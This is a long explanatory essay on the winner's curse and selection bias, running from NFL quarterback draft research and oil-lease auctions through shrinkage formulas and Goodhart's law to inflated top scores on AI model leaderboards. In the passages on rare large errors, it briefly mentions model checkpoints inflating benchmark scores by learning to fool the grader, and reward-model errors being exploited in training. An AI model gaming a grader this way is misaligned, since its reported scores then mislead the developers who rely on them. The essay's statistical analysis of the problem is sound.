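Before this research appeared in print, the writer Malcolm Gladwell used it in an essay about how hard it is to predict who will teach well. He wrote that Berri and Simmons had found "no connection" between where teams drafted a quarterback and how well he played. The psychologist Steven Pinker, reviewing Gladwell's book in *The New York Times*, called this "simply not true". When Gladwell asked for evidence, Pinker pointed to several online analyses, including one by the measurement specialist Eric Loken on the blog of Criteria Corp, a company that sells employment tests. Gladwell thought a peer-reviewed paper should outweigh blog posts. Pinker replied that academics who write about sports have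 to answer to "statistics-savvy amateurs", and that this time the amateurs were right.

"No connection" is a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes, but Berri has since said much the same. In The Ringer's *Derek and David Berri discuss the complicated process* (2022), he said there was no statistical relationship between draft position and performance per play, though he accepts that early picks play more. According to the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Berri Gladwell Loken football update*, the real disagreement is about what playing time means. Berri treats it as a distortion that researchers should remove. Loken thinks it contains some of the best evidence available, because coaches see every practice and have good reason to play their best man.

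### The players who disappear

Phil Birnbaum, who blogs about baseball and football statistics, explained the problem with per-play figures in Sabermetric Research's *Are early NFL draft picks no better than late draft picks?*. Suppose a lottery sells one kind of ticket that wins $10 a fifth of the time and another that wins $10 a twentieth of the time. Everyone would prefer the first kind, but every winning ticket is worth the same $10. A study of only the quarterbacks who played regularly is like a study of only the winning tickets. Boulier and colleagues estimate that just 24% of quarterbacks drafted in the third round or later last five years in the league. The rest have little or no effect on the per-play averages.

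Dropouts also distort comparisons among quarterbacks who do play. In an example from Birnbaum's second post, each quarterback has a talent rating from 1 to 5 and lasts that many seasons. The first-round quarterbacks are rated 5, 4, 4 and 3, an average of 4, and the second-round quarterbacks are rated 4, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 2. The true difference is 2, but the difference among those still playing shrinks as the weaker players leave.

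| Season | Average of first-round players still playing | Average of second-round players still playing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | None left | – |

A standard regression that treats each season as one observation and adjusts for experience estimates the difference at 1.15, little more than half the true difference. The league's own analysts found a similar problem in NFL Football Operations' *Building an NFL draft value chart*. The estimated rating of the weakest players at each pick stops falling around the third or fourth round, and the analysts think this is probably because players are missing from the data, not because talent is equal from there on.

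Birnbaum's lottery slightly overstates the case because it assumes that all winners are equally good. If scouts can recognize degrees of talent, early picks who become regulars should also be better than late picks who do. A reader of Birnbaum's blog who signs as MGL found this in baseball. He looked at players drafted since 2000, counting only seasons in which a batter came to the plate at least 100 times. On a scale where the league's better hitters reach about .360, the first ten picks averaged .360 and later picks averaged .340. So leaving out the dropouts should reduce the advantage of early picks but need not remove it. If the advantage disappears completely in football, either football scouts are worse than baseball scouts at judging degrees of talent or the data are too noisy to show the difference.

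The analyst Brian Burke looked at the quarterbacks whom the 100-play minimum excludes. According to another reader of Birnbaum's blog, they played at about the 6th percentile. Including them produced a clear relationship between draft position and performance. Berri replied that quarterbacks improve as they play, so a substitute's few games make him look worse than he would become. That is fair, because a late pick who starts badly seldom gets another chance. But this improvement would have to account for a very large difference, and nobody has shown that it does.

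The cognitive-test study by Boone and colleagues offers some further evidence, although it didn't address this dispute directly. It set a minimum of only four games for inclusion, and draft position explained 32% of the variation in passer rating, which measures effectiveness per pass. The sample of 42 quarterbacks is too small to settle the dispute, but the result is hard to reconcile with "no connection".

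Boulier and colleagues included every drafted player, even those who never played. They counted the years each quarterback played and the passes he threw, and gave a passer rating of zero to anyone who never threw one. After studying the drafts of 1974 to 2005, they concluded that teams are very good at evaluating quarterbacks and receivers, though far from perfect. A rating of zero is harsh on a quarterback who never got the chance to play, but it is probably closer to the truth than assuming, as Berri's argument requires, that he would have done as well as those who did play.

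### A result that is "not significant"

Berri and Simmons estimated the effect of draft position in one of their regressions and found no statistically significant effect. They concluded that quarterbacks taken earlier do not appear to perform any better. Birnbaum objected that their estimate was close to what most fans would expect. Being drafted 100 places earlier was associated with a passer rating 1.9 points higher, enough to move a quarterback up two or three places in the league's rankings.

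The estimate was very uncertain, with a margin of error that ran from about 5 points in favour of the later pick to about 9 points in favour of the earlier one. "Not significant" means only that zero is among the plausible values, and here a 9-point difference was plausible too, which is large for professional quarterbacks. To show that draft position hardly matters, the study would have needed enough data to rule out all but small effects.

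Another weakness of the regression is that it used draft positions estimated from the quarterbacks' college statistics and combine results instead of their actual positions. These factors account for only about 20% of the variation in the real draft order. This measure of teams' judgment left out anything else they had learned, for instance from film or private workouts.

Quarterbacks are still hard to predict. Teams drafted 45 in the first round from 2000 to 2016, and only 19 of them got a second contract with the team that picked them, according to an ESPN count cited in theScore's *So many traps await NFL teams trying to find a star QB* (2021). The evidence supports a modest version of Berri and Simmons's claim, that teams' forecasts are rough and often wrong, but not the claim that teams would do as well by picking at random.

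### Do early picks get chances they haven't earned?

Playing time is weaker evidence of quality if coaches give early picks extra chances. A team that used a high pick on a player may keep playing him to justify the choice. The pick is a sunk cost, which the team can't get back, so it shouldn't affect who plays.

Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that basketball teams gave early picks more playing time than their performance justified and kept them in the league longer. Camerer and Weber (1999) paid more attention to rival explanations and still found the effect, though it was smaller. In García-Rubio and colleagues' data, draft position has a correlation above 0.5 with the points a basketball player scores as a rookie. Because a player can score only when he is on the court, that correlation reflects both his ability and his coach's willingness to play him.

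Gogos and colleagues think Australian clubs do the same, because draft order predicted how many matches players played much better than it predicted their ratings. This evidence is at best suggestive, because only 536 of the 1,488 players had a rating. If clubs quickly drop weak late picks, the late picks who remain will be good, and draft order will hardly predict ratings even if every coach is fair.

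A reader of Gelman's blog proposed using Berri's own findings to test whether coaches favour early picks. If they do, a late pick has to be better than an early one to get onto the field, so the late picks who play should perform better per play. If the two groups perform equally, coaches are probably fair, and early picks play more because they are better. Berri usually finds that they perform equally, which by this reasoning undermines his own interpretation.

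His finding that the top ten picks did worse than later ones could be a sign of favouritism, but those quarterbacks also tend to join the worst teams. Berri told The Ringer that this was part of the explanation, since a quarterback's figures depend on the players around him. Comparing averages is also a crude test, because favouritism mainly affects players a coach is close to benching. Another suggestion on Gelman's blog was to see how playing time changes when a new coach arrives, since he has less reason to defend his predecessor's picks.

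### A formula and the scouts

If teams weigh the evidence badly, a statistical formula might do better. Craig and Winchester collected data on 590 college quarterbacks whose last season was between 2005 and 2013. Good college passing was the most important factor in reaching the NFL. For the 61 who played enough in the NFL to be measured, they used each man's best season in his first five years. Among these players, how well a quarterback ran with the ball in college predicted his NFL performance, but how well he passed did not.

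Range restriction probably explains much of this contrast. Teams had already removed the poor passers, while the remaining quarterbacks still differed a good deal as runners. The contrast therefore doesn't show that passing is unimportant. Rushing still helped predict performance when the model included ESPN's scouting grades, which suggests that the scouts gave it too little weight.

Before the 2025 draft, Winchester (2025) forecast how well six quarterbacks would play in *2025 NFL draft can our algorithm beat the scouts*. Each forecast is the best score the player was expected to reach in his first five seasons on ESPN's Total Quarterback Rating (QBR), which runs from 0 to 100. The formula uses the scouts' grades as well as rushing, so it corrects the scouts more than it replaces them. The table also includes results from *Statistics for Quarterbacks Drafted in 2025*, which are given in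 the older passer rating and so are on a different scale from the forecasts.

| Quarterback | Forecast QBR | Scouts' grade | Draft pick | Passes in 2025 | Passer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaxson Dart | 56.6 | 87 | 25th | 339 | 91.7 |
| Cam Ward | 56.3 | 90 | 1st | 540 | 80.2 |
| Jalen Milroe | 53.8 | 81 | 92nd | 0 | – |
| Quinn Ewers | 50.3 | 82 | 231st | 83 | 85.5 |
| Dillon Gabriel | 49.9 | 61 | 94th | 185 | 80.8 |
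| Shedeur Sanders | 49.0 | 90 | 144th | 212 | 68.1 |

The formula was right about the players it ranked first and last. Dart, whom it ranked first, had a QBR of 57.5, the highest of any rookie (Winchester, 2026). Sanders, whom it ranked last but the scouts had graded joint first, had the lowest passer rating of the five who threw a pass. Ward did badly, with a QBR of 33.2, which was 28th in the league (theScore, 2026).

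Milroe, the formula's third choice, never threw a pass, so any comparison of passer ratings leaves him out. That makes the formula look better than it should, just as missing players make late draft picks look better. The scouts were also ESPN's, not the teams' own. Teams drafted 143 players before Sanders, so they evidently disagreed with ESPN's scouts about him. The formula beat one published set of grades in one year, which is a weaker achievement than beating the teams.

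Winchester also says that the formula's predictions have matched actual performance more closely than predictions from scouts' grades alone. That comparison means little if it uses the same quarterbacks the researchers used to build the formula, because adding a variable to a regression can't worsen its fit to the same data. Forecasts published before a draft are a fairer test, and these have four more seasons to run. Dart has already passed his predicted best. Ward, the first pick, still ranked ahead of Dart in PFF's *Re-ranking the quarterbacks from the 2025 NFL Draft* after their first season.

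## Why does the highest scorer usually fall short of its score?

The winner's curse can arise even when the people making the estimates are honest, careful and right on average. Imperfect measurement and choosing whichever candidate measures best are enough to cause it. The top candidate typically owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck, and it usually falls short of that score later because the luck doesn't last.

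This explains part of the disappointment with early draft picks without assuming that anyone is foolish. It also lets a chooser estimate beforehand how far the highest scorer will probably fall short of its score.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971. Oil companies had been bidding in sealed auctions for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Their investments had returned less than a local credit union would have paid, not counting the years before 1950, when land was cheaper.

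Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts give an estimate that is right on average. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. Their estimates can be right on average over all tracts and still be too high for the tracts they win. *On Competitive Bidding*, a paper from 1975, put this reasoning into a mathematical model and found that it held well beyond oil. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the engineers' article was the first to use the term "winner's curse".

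Thaler, who also worked on the football draft study, collected evidence on how the auctions turned out in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found that 62% had no oil or gas and only 22% made a profit. Another analysis of the same sales, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by cutting all their bids.

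Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner either loses money or, in the milder form, gets less than it estimated but may still make a profit. A draft can produce either form, but a developer choosing among its own checkpoints faces only the milder one because it isn't bidding against anyone.

*Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) showed that the milder form can occur without an auction. One person comparing several options will favour the ones he has overestimated, just as the bidder who has overestimated the prize tends to win an auction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this version and proposed a correction. It also cites an even earlier case, K. C. Brown's 1974 note on why companies' revenue estimates for investment projects seemed biased.

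### Score, true quality and error

The usual model splits a score into two parts:

score = true quality + error

For a checkpoint on a benchmark, true quality means the accuracy it would reach on an endless supply of similar questions. The error is the luck of which questions came up. Suppose that errors average zero and have nothing to do with quality. The variances (squared standard deviations) of the two parts then add up to the variance of the scores, and the reliability of the test is the share that comes from real differences:

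reliability = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)

A chooser sees the score and wants to know the true quality. The best straight-line prediction has a slope equal to the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the scores. The error is unrelated to quality, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is simply the variance of true quality. The slope is therefore the reliability:

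expected true quality = average + reliability × (score − average)

To estimate a checkpoint's quality, multiply its score's distance from the group average by the score's reliability. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the average, and no other formula predicts better if quality and error both follow bell curves. With a reliability of 0.5, a checkpoint that scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. On a fresh test it will tend to score about 2 points above average, although it hasn't changed. This regression to the mean also happens at the bottom, where the checkpoint in last place has probably been unlucky.

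The remaining piece is how high the top score will be. Take *n* scores from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the highest to equal *x*, one of the *n* scores must equal *x* and the other *n* − 1 must fall below it. With φ for the height of the bell curve and Φ for the chance of falling below a given value, the expected maximum is

g(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*

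| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Multiplying that figure by the standard deviation of the scores gives the winner's expected lead over the average. If the candidates are all equally good, the entire lead is luck.

### Ten checkpoints

A developer tests ten checkpoints on 500 questions each, and they average about 75%. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. First suppose each checkpoint gets its own random set of questions, so the errors in their scores are independent.

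1. The standard deviation of the error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 500), or 1.94 points, which makes its variance 3.75.
2. The variance of the scores is 1 + 3.75 = 4.75, and their standard deviation is 2.18 points.
3. The reliability is 1 ÷ 4.75, or 0.21.
4. The winner's expected lead is 1.54 × 2.18, or about 3.4 points.
5. Its expected true advantage is 0.21 × 3.4, or about 0.7 points.

The developer sees a score of about 78.4% but should expect about 75.7% on new questions. Choosing by score still helped, because a checkpoint picked at random would be expected to do no better than average. With a perfect test, the developer would have picked a checkpoint about 1.5 points better than average.

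Developers usually give every checkpoint the same questions, so if the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together. If the errors correlate at 0.8, then 80% of the error variance, or 3.0, is shared and can't affect the ranking. Only the remaining 0.75 can change how the checkpoints rank.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 1 |
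| Error variance that affects the ranking | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of scores around the shared level | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| Reliability of the differences | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Winner's lead in score | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Winner's true advantage | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

Testing every checkpoint on the same questions lets the developer pick a better one, and one that falls less far short of its score, for the same amount of testing. But the winner's score still includes the luck that all the checkpoints share. This shared luck has a standard deviation of 1.7 points here, so the whole group may do noticeably better or worse on the next set of questions.

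Testing more candidates yields a better checkpoint, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more. With 100 checkpoints and independent errors, the winner's lead in score grows from 3.4 to 5.5 points, while its true advantage grows only from 0.7 to 1.2.

De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, study the general case of several models tested on one shared set of questions. If the models are equally good and their errors follow bell curves, the inflation of the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions cut it in half. They also prove that real differences between models can only reduce the inflation. With ten identical checkpoints, tested separately on 500 questions each, the winner's score would be inflated by about 3.0 points, compared with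 a little over 2.6 points in the worked example with independent errors.

### A good choice with a bad forecast

The shrinkage formula uses the same average and reliability for every checkpoint given the same test, so it narrows the gaps between candidates without changing their order. The top scorer is therefore still the best guess at which checkpoint is strongest, and the chooser's only mistake is expecting it to perform as well as its score suggests.

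Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options whose true values are equally spaced. In the table, one unit is the standard deviation of the error in each estimate. The figures for overestimation come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction of a mistake in their simulation.

| Gap between one option and the next | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
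|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the chooser picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time and still overestimates it by about half a unit. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

People don't seem to allow for this shortfall. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, especially when the options were close in value, numerous, or more uncertain. This optimism comes from taking estimates at face value, so it doesn't require a motive to defend the choice. A similar mistake may explain why scouts, in the analysis that Massey and Thaler mention, predicted more exceptional careers than occurred. If a scout reports his raw impression of every player, his highest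 grades will be too high on average, even if his grades as a whole are not. Massey and Thaler's psychological explanation is still needed, because a scout who understood this effect would lower those grades before reporting them.

Shrinkage corrects the forecast. Smith and Winkler call their version of it "disciplined skepticism". If the assumed average and reliability are right, the shrunken estimate of the winner is neither too high nor too low on average, however many candidates there were. Reliability is hard to estimate because nobody observes the true spread in quality. A developer can estimate that spread by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, which in the example with independent errors gives 4.75 − 3.75 = 1. But ten scores are too few to estimate their variance precisely. That estimate could easily be 2.5 or 7, which would put the estimated true variance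 below zero or above 3. Records from earlier training runs would help if those runs resembled the present one.

Methods that estimate the spread and the individual values together make the best use of such records. Smith and Winkler used one. So did "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", an article the statistician Andrew Gelman co-wrote, which he recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) came out a year after theirs.

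### When the ranking misleads

The order of the scores can be trusted only if the test measures every candidate equally well. Suppose, as before, that the average is 75% and the standard deviation of true quality is 1 point, but checkpoint A has answered 100 questions and checkpoint B has answered 2,000.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Score | 80% | 77% |
| Error variance | 18.75 | 0.94 |
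| Reliability | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Expected true quality | 75.3% | 76.0% |

The formula keeps only 5% of A's 5-point lead over the average but about half of B's 2-point lead, so B comes out ahead. A would come first in a ranking by score alone, and the more candidates with short tests there are, the more likely one of them is to come first by luck.

When a quarterback beats Peyton Manning's career passer rating on only a few passes, shrinkage pulls his rating nearly to the average and barely changes Manning's. Berri and Simmons's 100-play minimum is a cruder fix for the same problem. It drops players with too few plays instead of shrinking their figures.

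Shrinkage can also reverse the ranking of two candidates when they come from groups with different averages. A checkpoint's high score should shrink toward a lower average if the other checkpoints in its run scored poorly than if it came from a stronger run.

### Errors that a second test repeats

The errors discussed so far come from luck, which changes on a second test with new questions. But a score can also differ from what the chooser cares about in a way that stays the same on every test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Measuring the players again more accurately wouldn't help, because the error lies in treating height as ability, and a tall player who can't shoot would still measure as tall.

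For a checkpoint, the fuller model is

score = quality on the target + mismatch + chance

The mismatch is whatever makes a checkpoint better or worse at the benchmark than at the work the developer wants done, such as skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Suppose that, in the example with independent errors, half of the 1 point of true variance comes from usefulness and half from this skill, and the two are unrelated. The winner still leads by 3.4 points when the developer selects it. A held-out test made of new questions from the same benchmark shows a lead of about 0.7, which reveals how much of the original lead was luck. The winner's lead in usefulness is only about 0.35, but no number of new questions from the same benchmark would reveal the difference between 0.7 and 0.35.

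When the mismatch varies between checkpoints, choosing the top scorer favours those that the benchmark overrates. If the mismatch were the same for every checkpoint, the scores would be wrong but the ranking would still be right.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how convincing a repeated error can look. It examines research that uses past data to make better decisions, such as which city to send a refugee to. Nobody can observe how someone would have fared in a different city, so researchers commonly estimate the missing outcomes with a statistical model. They use such models both to choose a decision rule and to estimate how much it would improve results. Of 55 papers of this kind from one leading journal, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose the rule.

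A common precaution is to split the data, then fit one model to choose an option and another to evaluate it. This removes the ordinary winner's curse because the second model's random errors are independent of the first's. But it fails if both models are wrong in the same direction. Bastani and colleagues construct a simple example in which the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose to a peak of 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data fits a straight line to half of it, and the line is nearly perfect except in the last hundredth of the range. It predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the researcher chooses that dose and gets no benefit. A line fitted to the other half of the data would be identical and make the same wrong prediction.

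They then simulated a refugee program in which no method of assigning people to cities could beat chance. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%, well within the 22–75% range in published studies. However, after hearing the criticism, one of the research groups produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish real gains.

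Splitting does work when each option can be measured directly. If a benchmark has known right answers, anyone can mark the chosen checkpoint's answers to new questions, so a held-out test gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on that kind of question. The problem returns when an AI judge does the marking. A judge that favors long answers will also favor them on the held-out questions, so the test will confirm the lead of a checkpoint that won by being long-winded. Changing to another judge helps only if the second one doesn't share the bias.

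### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case in which pursuing a measure stops serving its purpose. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these cases into four kinds.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The ten-checkpoint example uses this model, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking the score by the right amount. If the error is only luck, the test's reliability determines that amount. If there is also a lasting mismatch between the score and the target,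 the chooser needs to know how the two have been related in the past. Football has decades of finished careers that can show this, although mostly for players whom teams had selected.

In the extremal kind, choosing a very high score means going outside the range where the proxy was known to work. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, an AI judge that rewards fuller answers might work well on answers of a few paragraphs but badly when a checkpoint writes ten pages. We can't use past data to estimate how much to shrink such a score if the data include no similar cases.

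Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to change the measure. If a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests will rise, but a score on one will predict the other less well than before. A sprinter who practises only his start might likewise improve his 40-yard time without becoming a better receiver. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

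Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal kinds, so they affect even a developer who only picks from existing checkpoints. If the developer then trains the next model to do well on the benchmark, the causal kind can appear too. A buyer also has to consider the adversarial kind, because sellers know which scores buyers look at.

### Rare, very large errors

The rule that the top scorer is still the best guess requires that all candidates be measured equally well and that very large errors be extremely rare, as they are when errors follow a bell curve.

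The table compares the chances that an ordinary candidate and a good one will clear a bar, for three kinds of error. The bar's height is measured from the ordinary candidate's true quality. The good candidate is 1 point better, so it needs 1 point less luck. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. With exponential errors, the chance of an error above *x* is e^(−*x*), and with power-law errors it is *x*^(−2.5), which shrinks much more slowly as *x* grows.

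| Height of the bar | Good candidate's advantage, bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 17 times as likely | 2.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 points | 290 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 points | 15,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

If the errors in scores follow a bell curve, a higher score makes it more likely that the candidate is good. If the errors follow a power law, a candidate with a very high score has almost certainly had an enormous error. Such an error is nearly as likely for an ordinary candidate as for a good one, so a very high score is weak evidence of quality.

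El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the distribution of errors affects selection. When errors follow a bell curve, narrowing the selection to fewer top scorers keeps raising their average quality. When errors are exponential and quality has an upper limit, the improvement levels off. When errors follow a power law and quality has an upper limit, the average rises, peaks and then falls sharply, until the selected candidates are no better than the whole pool. Near the top, higher scores can go with lower quality.

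When errors follow a power law, even a measure that correlates with quality at 0.99 can become harmful when someone keeps less than the top 14%, but this depends heavily on how quality is distributed. If quality also follows a power law, with less extreme values than the errors, selection becomes harmful only when it is far stricter. If quality has the more extreme values, a very high score is excellent evidence, and selection should be as strict as possible. Patrick Mahomes's talent might be such an outlier.

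El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a designer choosing a setting for a content recommender. The designer's measure underestimated how addictive the content would be, but it correlated with users' real satisfaction at 0.8. Among 100,000 settings, the best had a real value of 56,539. The setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a real value of 986. They don't offer this toy case as evidence that the same thing happens in practice.

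Training toward a score raises the same issue as selecting by it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied models trained on a reward that a computer has learned to estimate from people's feedback, so the reward contains errors. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but Kwa and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem if very large errors in the reward are common enough.

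On an ordinary benchmark, a mismatch between score and ability is a bigger worry than luck with the questions. On 500 questions at 75% accuracy, a checkpoint has less than one chance in a million of gaining 10 points by luck. A mismatch can easily be that large, for example if its training data included the answers or it learned to fool the grader. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has such a flaw, and the flaw adds enough points to guarantee first place. A developer choosing among ten candidates then has a 1% chance of picking a flawed one, while an automated search through a thousand has a 63% chance.

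## How much are the leading scores on AI leaderboards inflated?

Public leaderboards often rank dozens of models on a few hundred tasks, so luck should help whichever model comes first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck typically inflated the leading score by about one percentage point across 14 benchmarks. ("SOTA" means "state of the art", the usual term for a record score.) This inflation is small compared with the difference between a strong model and a weak one, but larger than many of the gaps between top models.

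### Ranking the models again on resampled tasks

The method requires every model's result on every task. One of the 14 benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. Flaws in its questions have made it much less useful, but it is still a good example of how luck affects a ranking. In February 2026 it had 173 entries, most of them a model combined with the agent software that runs it. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, shared first place at 79.2%.

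Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation of first place in four steps:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all 173 entries on them.
2. Take the entry that comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because luck has a larger effect on 268 tasks than on 500.

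The full set of 500 represents the true scores, and each draw represents a leaderboard. The winner of a draw scored about 1.5 points higher on it than on the full set, which puts the estimated inflation of first place at 1.12 points. The same calculation gives a smaller figure for second place. Because the two leaders had tied, the researchers subtracted the average of the two estimates, 0.90 points, from both, for a corrected score of 78.3%. The third entry's score falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' margin over it shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

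Each draw uses only 268 tasks because a draw of 500 would underestimate the inflation. Suppose two equally good entries differ by a point on the full set purely by luck. The method treats this gap as real, so the luckier entry has an advantage in every draw and wins too often. In a smaller draw, random differences are larger and the false gap matters less. The drawback is that real gaps also matter less. On SWE-bench Verified, even smaller draws give estimates of first-place inflation as high as 1.9 points, so 1.12 is at the low end of the plausible estimates.

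The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks. The leading group contains the entries whose order can't be determined from the tasks, according to a rule explained below.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Inflation | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 points | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 | 9 |
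| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.2 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds one point on seven. The two largest figures come from benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Tau2-Bench's retail and telecom tests each have 114 tasks, yet the top score is inflated by 2.2 points in retail and by less in telecom. The telecom leader is well ahead of its rivals and gets nearly everything right, so luck can add little to its score. Some of the data are old (the WildBench results date from August 2024), so the table shows roughly how large the effect is, but not which models lead today.

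The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation estimated for the leaders of February 2026. The comparison is rough because the previous record holder was probably lucky too, so some of the luck cancels out in the difference between their scores. A gain of half a point is therefore weak evidence of progress, but the progress may still be real, and small gains can add up over a year.

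### How well the correction works

To test the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and used the other half as a held-out test of the winner. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score missed its held-out score by 2.38 points before correction and by 0.73 points after. (Both figures are larger than they would be for a full benchmark, because halving the tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large.)

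On some tests, the correction was much less accurate than its average. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6 of them. On the airline test, it removed 1.6 points too many. But on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the error from 1.96 points to 0.18.

The researchers also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every entry's true ability. The correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but most of the random error remained, so the typical error on a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. A corrected score of 78.3% could still easily be a point or two too high or too low.

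In the same simulation, a version of shrinkage that assumed one smooth curve for the abilities of all 173 entries removed only about a fifth of the inflation. The entries range from very weak to very strong, and luck is small compared with that spread, so the formula took only about 0.3 points off the top score. Luck matters much more near the top, where many entries are close together. A developer who shrinks scores toward an average should therefore be careful about which candidates to include in that average.

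The method can also correct a score that needs almost no correction. In another simulation, one model had a true success rate of 60% and the only other model had 50%. The better model almost always won and its score was hardly inflated, but the method still subtracted nearly 0.2 points.

Xu and colleagues note that they measured only the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains. A model might also answer differently on a second run, and an AI judge might give different marks. Training data that contain the answers, repeated submissions tuned to the benchmark and selective reporting can inflate scores further.

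### Whether the winner is the best model

Besides inflating the top score, luck can put the wrong model first. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third entry in 26%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues took the range of ranks that covered the middle 80% of its results. This range was 1st to 6th for both leaders. They then moved down the list, adding entries to the leading group as long as all the ranges shared at least one rank. The group included 13 of the 173 entries, or 24 when the ranges covered 95% of the results.

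The size of the leading group also depends on how independent the tasks are. If problems from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together, the group shrinks from 13 entries to 4, although the estimated inflation barely changes. The benchmark covers only 12 projects, so it is hard to tell which size is more accurate.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures how often the reported winner is truly the best. On data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time when the prompts were resampled. The paper proposes using an older statistical method, multiple comparisons with the best, which replaces the single winner with a set of every model that the evidence can't rule out as the best, allowing for the number of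 comparisons. In the tests, these sets included the true best at least 95% of the time and contained 8 to 35 models.

Buyers lose less than these percentages suggest. If ten models are almost equally good, the top scorer usually won't be the best of them, but a buyer who chooses it loses almost nothing. The expensive mistake is paying much more for the first-ranked model than for the sixth when the test can't reliably distinguish them, much as the football teams Massey and Thaler studied overvalued the earliest picks.

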